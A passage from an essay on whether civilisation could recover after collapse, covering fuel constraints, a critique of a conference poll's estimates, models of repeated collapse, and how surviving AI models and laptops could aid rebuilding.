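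Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, is optimistic about rebuilding much of the technology but worries about fuel. Making iron, bricks, cement and glass takes great heat, which during the industrial revolution came from easily mined coal. Much of that coal is now gone. In a 2015 essay he concluded that industrialising without coal would be very difficult at best. He did not rule it out, because charcoal can also smelt iron, as it still does in Brazil, and water and wind can drive machines.

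Rough arithmetic suggests that wood could supply much of the energy survivors would need at first. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales with wood would have taken about a third of the countries' land in 1800 and 150% of it by 1850. The 1850 figure is roughly one hectare of woodland per person. At that rate, 80 million survivors would need less than 90 million hectares, or about 2% of the world's present forests, while eight billion people would need about twice the forests that exist.

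A shortage of coal might therefore slow a small population less than Dartnell and MacAskill fear. Wood is bulky, though, so survivors would have to live near it or build canals to move it. They would also have to develop other sources of energy before their numbers grew too large. Some shallow coal also remains, for example in Wyoming's open-pit mines, but each decade of mining will leave less of it.

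### A conference poll and its limits

To estimate how much of humanity's long-term potential would be lost if industry stopped everywhere, Denkenberger and colleagues polled the audience of a presentation at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The average answer was 16%. Sandberg's estimate, which their paper uses in a second model, averaged 7%.

Both figures also cover losses that could follow a recovery, such as a lasting dictatorship or the worse values described above, so neither is the chance that civilisation would fail to recover. If failure to recover were the only loss and destroyed everything of value, 16% would correspond to an 84% chance of recovery.

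The average also depends heavily on how answers in the highest range were counted. People chose from four ranges, the highest being 10% to 100%. Denkenberger and colleagues counted every answer in that range as 30%, so someone who meant 12% counted the same as someone who meant 90%. About half of the audience chose that range, and their answers supply 15 of the average's 16 percentage points. Counting them all as 10% would lower the average to about 6%, and counting them all as 100% would raise it to about 51%.

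The respondents had also just heard a talk about the danger, and many were there because they already cared about such risks. No one has a case of global industrial collapse to learn from. For the loss of a tenth of the world's industry, one of the paper's two models assumes an average loss of 13% of long-term potential, and the other assumes 0.4%.

More elaborate models would not remove this problem. MichaelA (2020), in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, proposed breaking the question into parts and asking experts about each one. A commenter, Michael Wiebe, objected that the modeller's assumptions would almost entirely determine the results. MichaelA accepted that the uncertainty would probably stay very large, but thought such a model could still identify which disagreements matter most. The estimates above can reasonably be used in the same way, for instance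 to show that Rodriguez's optimism depends on there being no permanent trap.

### Repeated collapses

A society that recovers could collapse again. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Sasha Cooper therefore argues that what matters is the chance of eventually becoming safe, which for Cooper means settling other star systems. The post divides the future into states, including bare survival, pre-industrial life, industry, and a "time of perils" in which people can build weapons that could destroy their own civilisation. Each state has some probability of leading to each of the others.

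In the simplest version, those probabilities never change. Let *s* be the chance that a civilisation in the time of perils reaches safety, *c* the chance that it collapses without extinction, and *r* the chance of returning to the time of perils after a collapse. Adding up the routes with no collapse, one collapse, two collapses and so on gives a total chance of reaching safety of

*s* + *crs* + (*cr*)²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *cr*).

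If *s* is 60%, *c* is 30% and *r* is 95%, the total is about 84%. Just after a collapse, the total is 95% of that, or about 80%. In this version, therefore, a collapse reduces humanity's prospects only by the chance that humanity fails to recover.

Cooper thinks each attempt would probably be harder than the one before, because each civilisation uses the most accessible resources first. Coal and oil might be of little use after the first recovery, and phosphate rock for fertiliser might run out around the second or third. A second version of the model therefore lets the probabilities change with each collapse. If the probabilities fall quickly, a disaster that destroys resources, such as a nuclear war, does more harm than a pandemic that leaves them for later generations.

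Cooper's third version follows the time of perils year by year, so it can be used to estimate how ordinary economic damage affects a society's long-term prospects. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.2% and a depression sets progress back ten years, the society spends ten more years at risk, which adds about 2 percentage points to its chance of collapse. If a collapse reduces its long-term prospects by 20%, the depression reduces them by about 0.4% on average. Cooper offers these numbers only as a rough indication of scale. A severe slump caused by AI could do this kind of damage even if people could rebuild everything it destroyed.

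Even if recovery from each collapse is likely, the chance of recovering from all of them can fall quickly as their number grows. With a 95% chance each time, the chance of recovering from all of ten collapses is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This result depends heavily on what the 95% means.

| Number of collapses | 95% chance each time | Starts at 95% and falls by five points each time | 95% chance that recovery always works, 5% that it never does |
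|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% | 95% |

In the last column, the 5% is doubt about how the world works. The first recovery would remove that doubt, so later collapses would add no further danger. People who say that recovery is 95% likely seldom explain which interpretation they mean.

Blanco and colleagues simulate a society's collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Every year, technology grows by a fixed amount and the society uses up some of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out, or at random with a small annual probability that represents threats such as war or dangerous AI. It then stays inactive for some decades, after which a fixed share of the original resources becomes available again.

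Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. In the worst of them, the first stock of resources lasts about 240 years. The society is then inactive for 100 years, regains a tenth of its original resources, uses them up in 24 years, and collapses again. It is active for only 38% of the millennium. If it regained 80% of its resources each time, it would be active for about 70%. In most of the futures, the share of resources regained and how quickly the society used them up mattered more than the random threats.

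But the model can't show that a collapse is unrecoverable, because it makes every society recover after a set time. Its values come from the stories that define the futures rather than from observation, and some are odd. For example, Blanco and colleagues describe the future that uses up resources fastest as a low-impact society. Losing technology hardly affects the results, because a society counts as active whenever it has resources left, even if it has forgotten how to use most of them.

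### AI as an aid to rebuilding

The main weakness of recovery kits is that survivors may not understand them. An AI model could help because, unlike a book, it can answer questions. It can explain an unfamiliar word, translate a manual or adapt instructions to the materials people have. The same model could help survivors make soap in one place and repair a water pump in another.

Many copies of AI models would probably survive, because companies have published the files of many models. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, which a solar panel can power. The largest published models need several specialised chips, which together draw perhaps ten kilowatts. A small hydroelectric generator could supply that, if the survivors had one and could maintain the equipment. Private models would be much harder to recover from a ruined data centre.

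The hardware wouldn't last as long as good paper, which can survive for centuries. Without the international supply chain for advanced chips, survivors might be unable to replace the hardware for generations. If a community started with 1,000 working laptops and a tenth of the remaining ones failed each year, about 120 would still work after 20 years and about five after 50.

AI would therefore be most useful in the first few decades, when it could train people and produce instructions for later generations to keep on paper. The backup radio network mentioned earlier could support this. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten large shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer, at a cost of about $5 million. About 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The proposal predates ChatGPT and uses the printers for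 instructions that people have written and tested in advance. An AI model on the same laptops could answer questions about those instructions.

Survivors would also need to catch the model's mistakes. They could find out within minutes whether advice about wiring a radio worked, but advice about which seeds to plant might take a season to test, and a community with little stored food could starve if it was wrong. Experienced farmers, nurses and mechanics would notice many errors before anyone acted on them, but there would be fewer such experts if people had stopped learning these skills because AI did the work. Survivors of a disaster that AI had caused might also refuse to trust the models, with good reason if someone could have tampered with them.

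A model can train new checkers if people use it to learn, and the Turkish experiment described earlier suggests it should give hints instead of answers. Survivors in a hurry would be tempted to ask only for answers, but communities that also learned the reasons behind them would be better prepared when their last computer failed.
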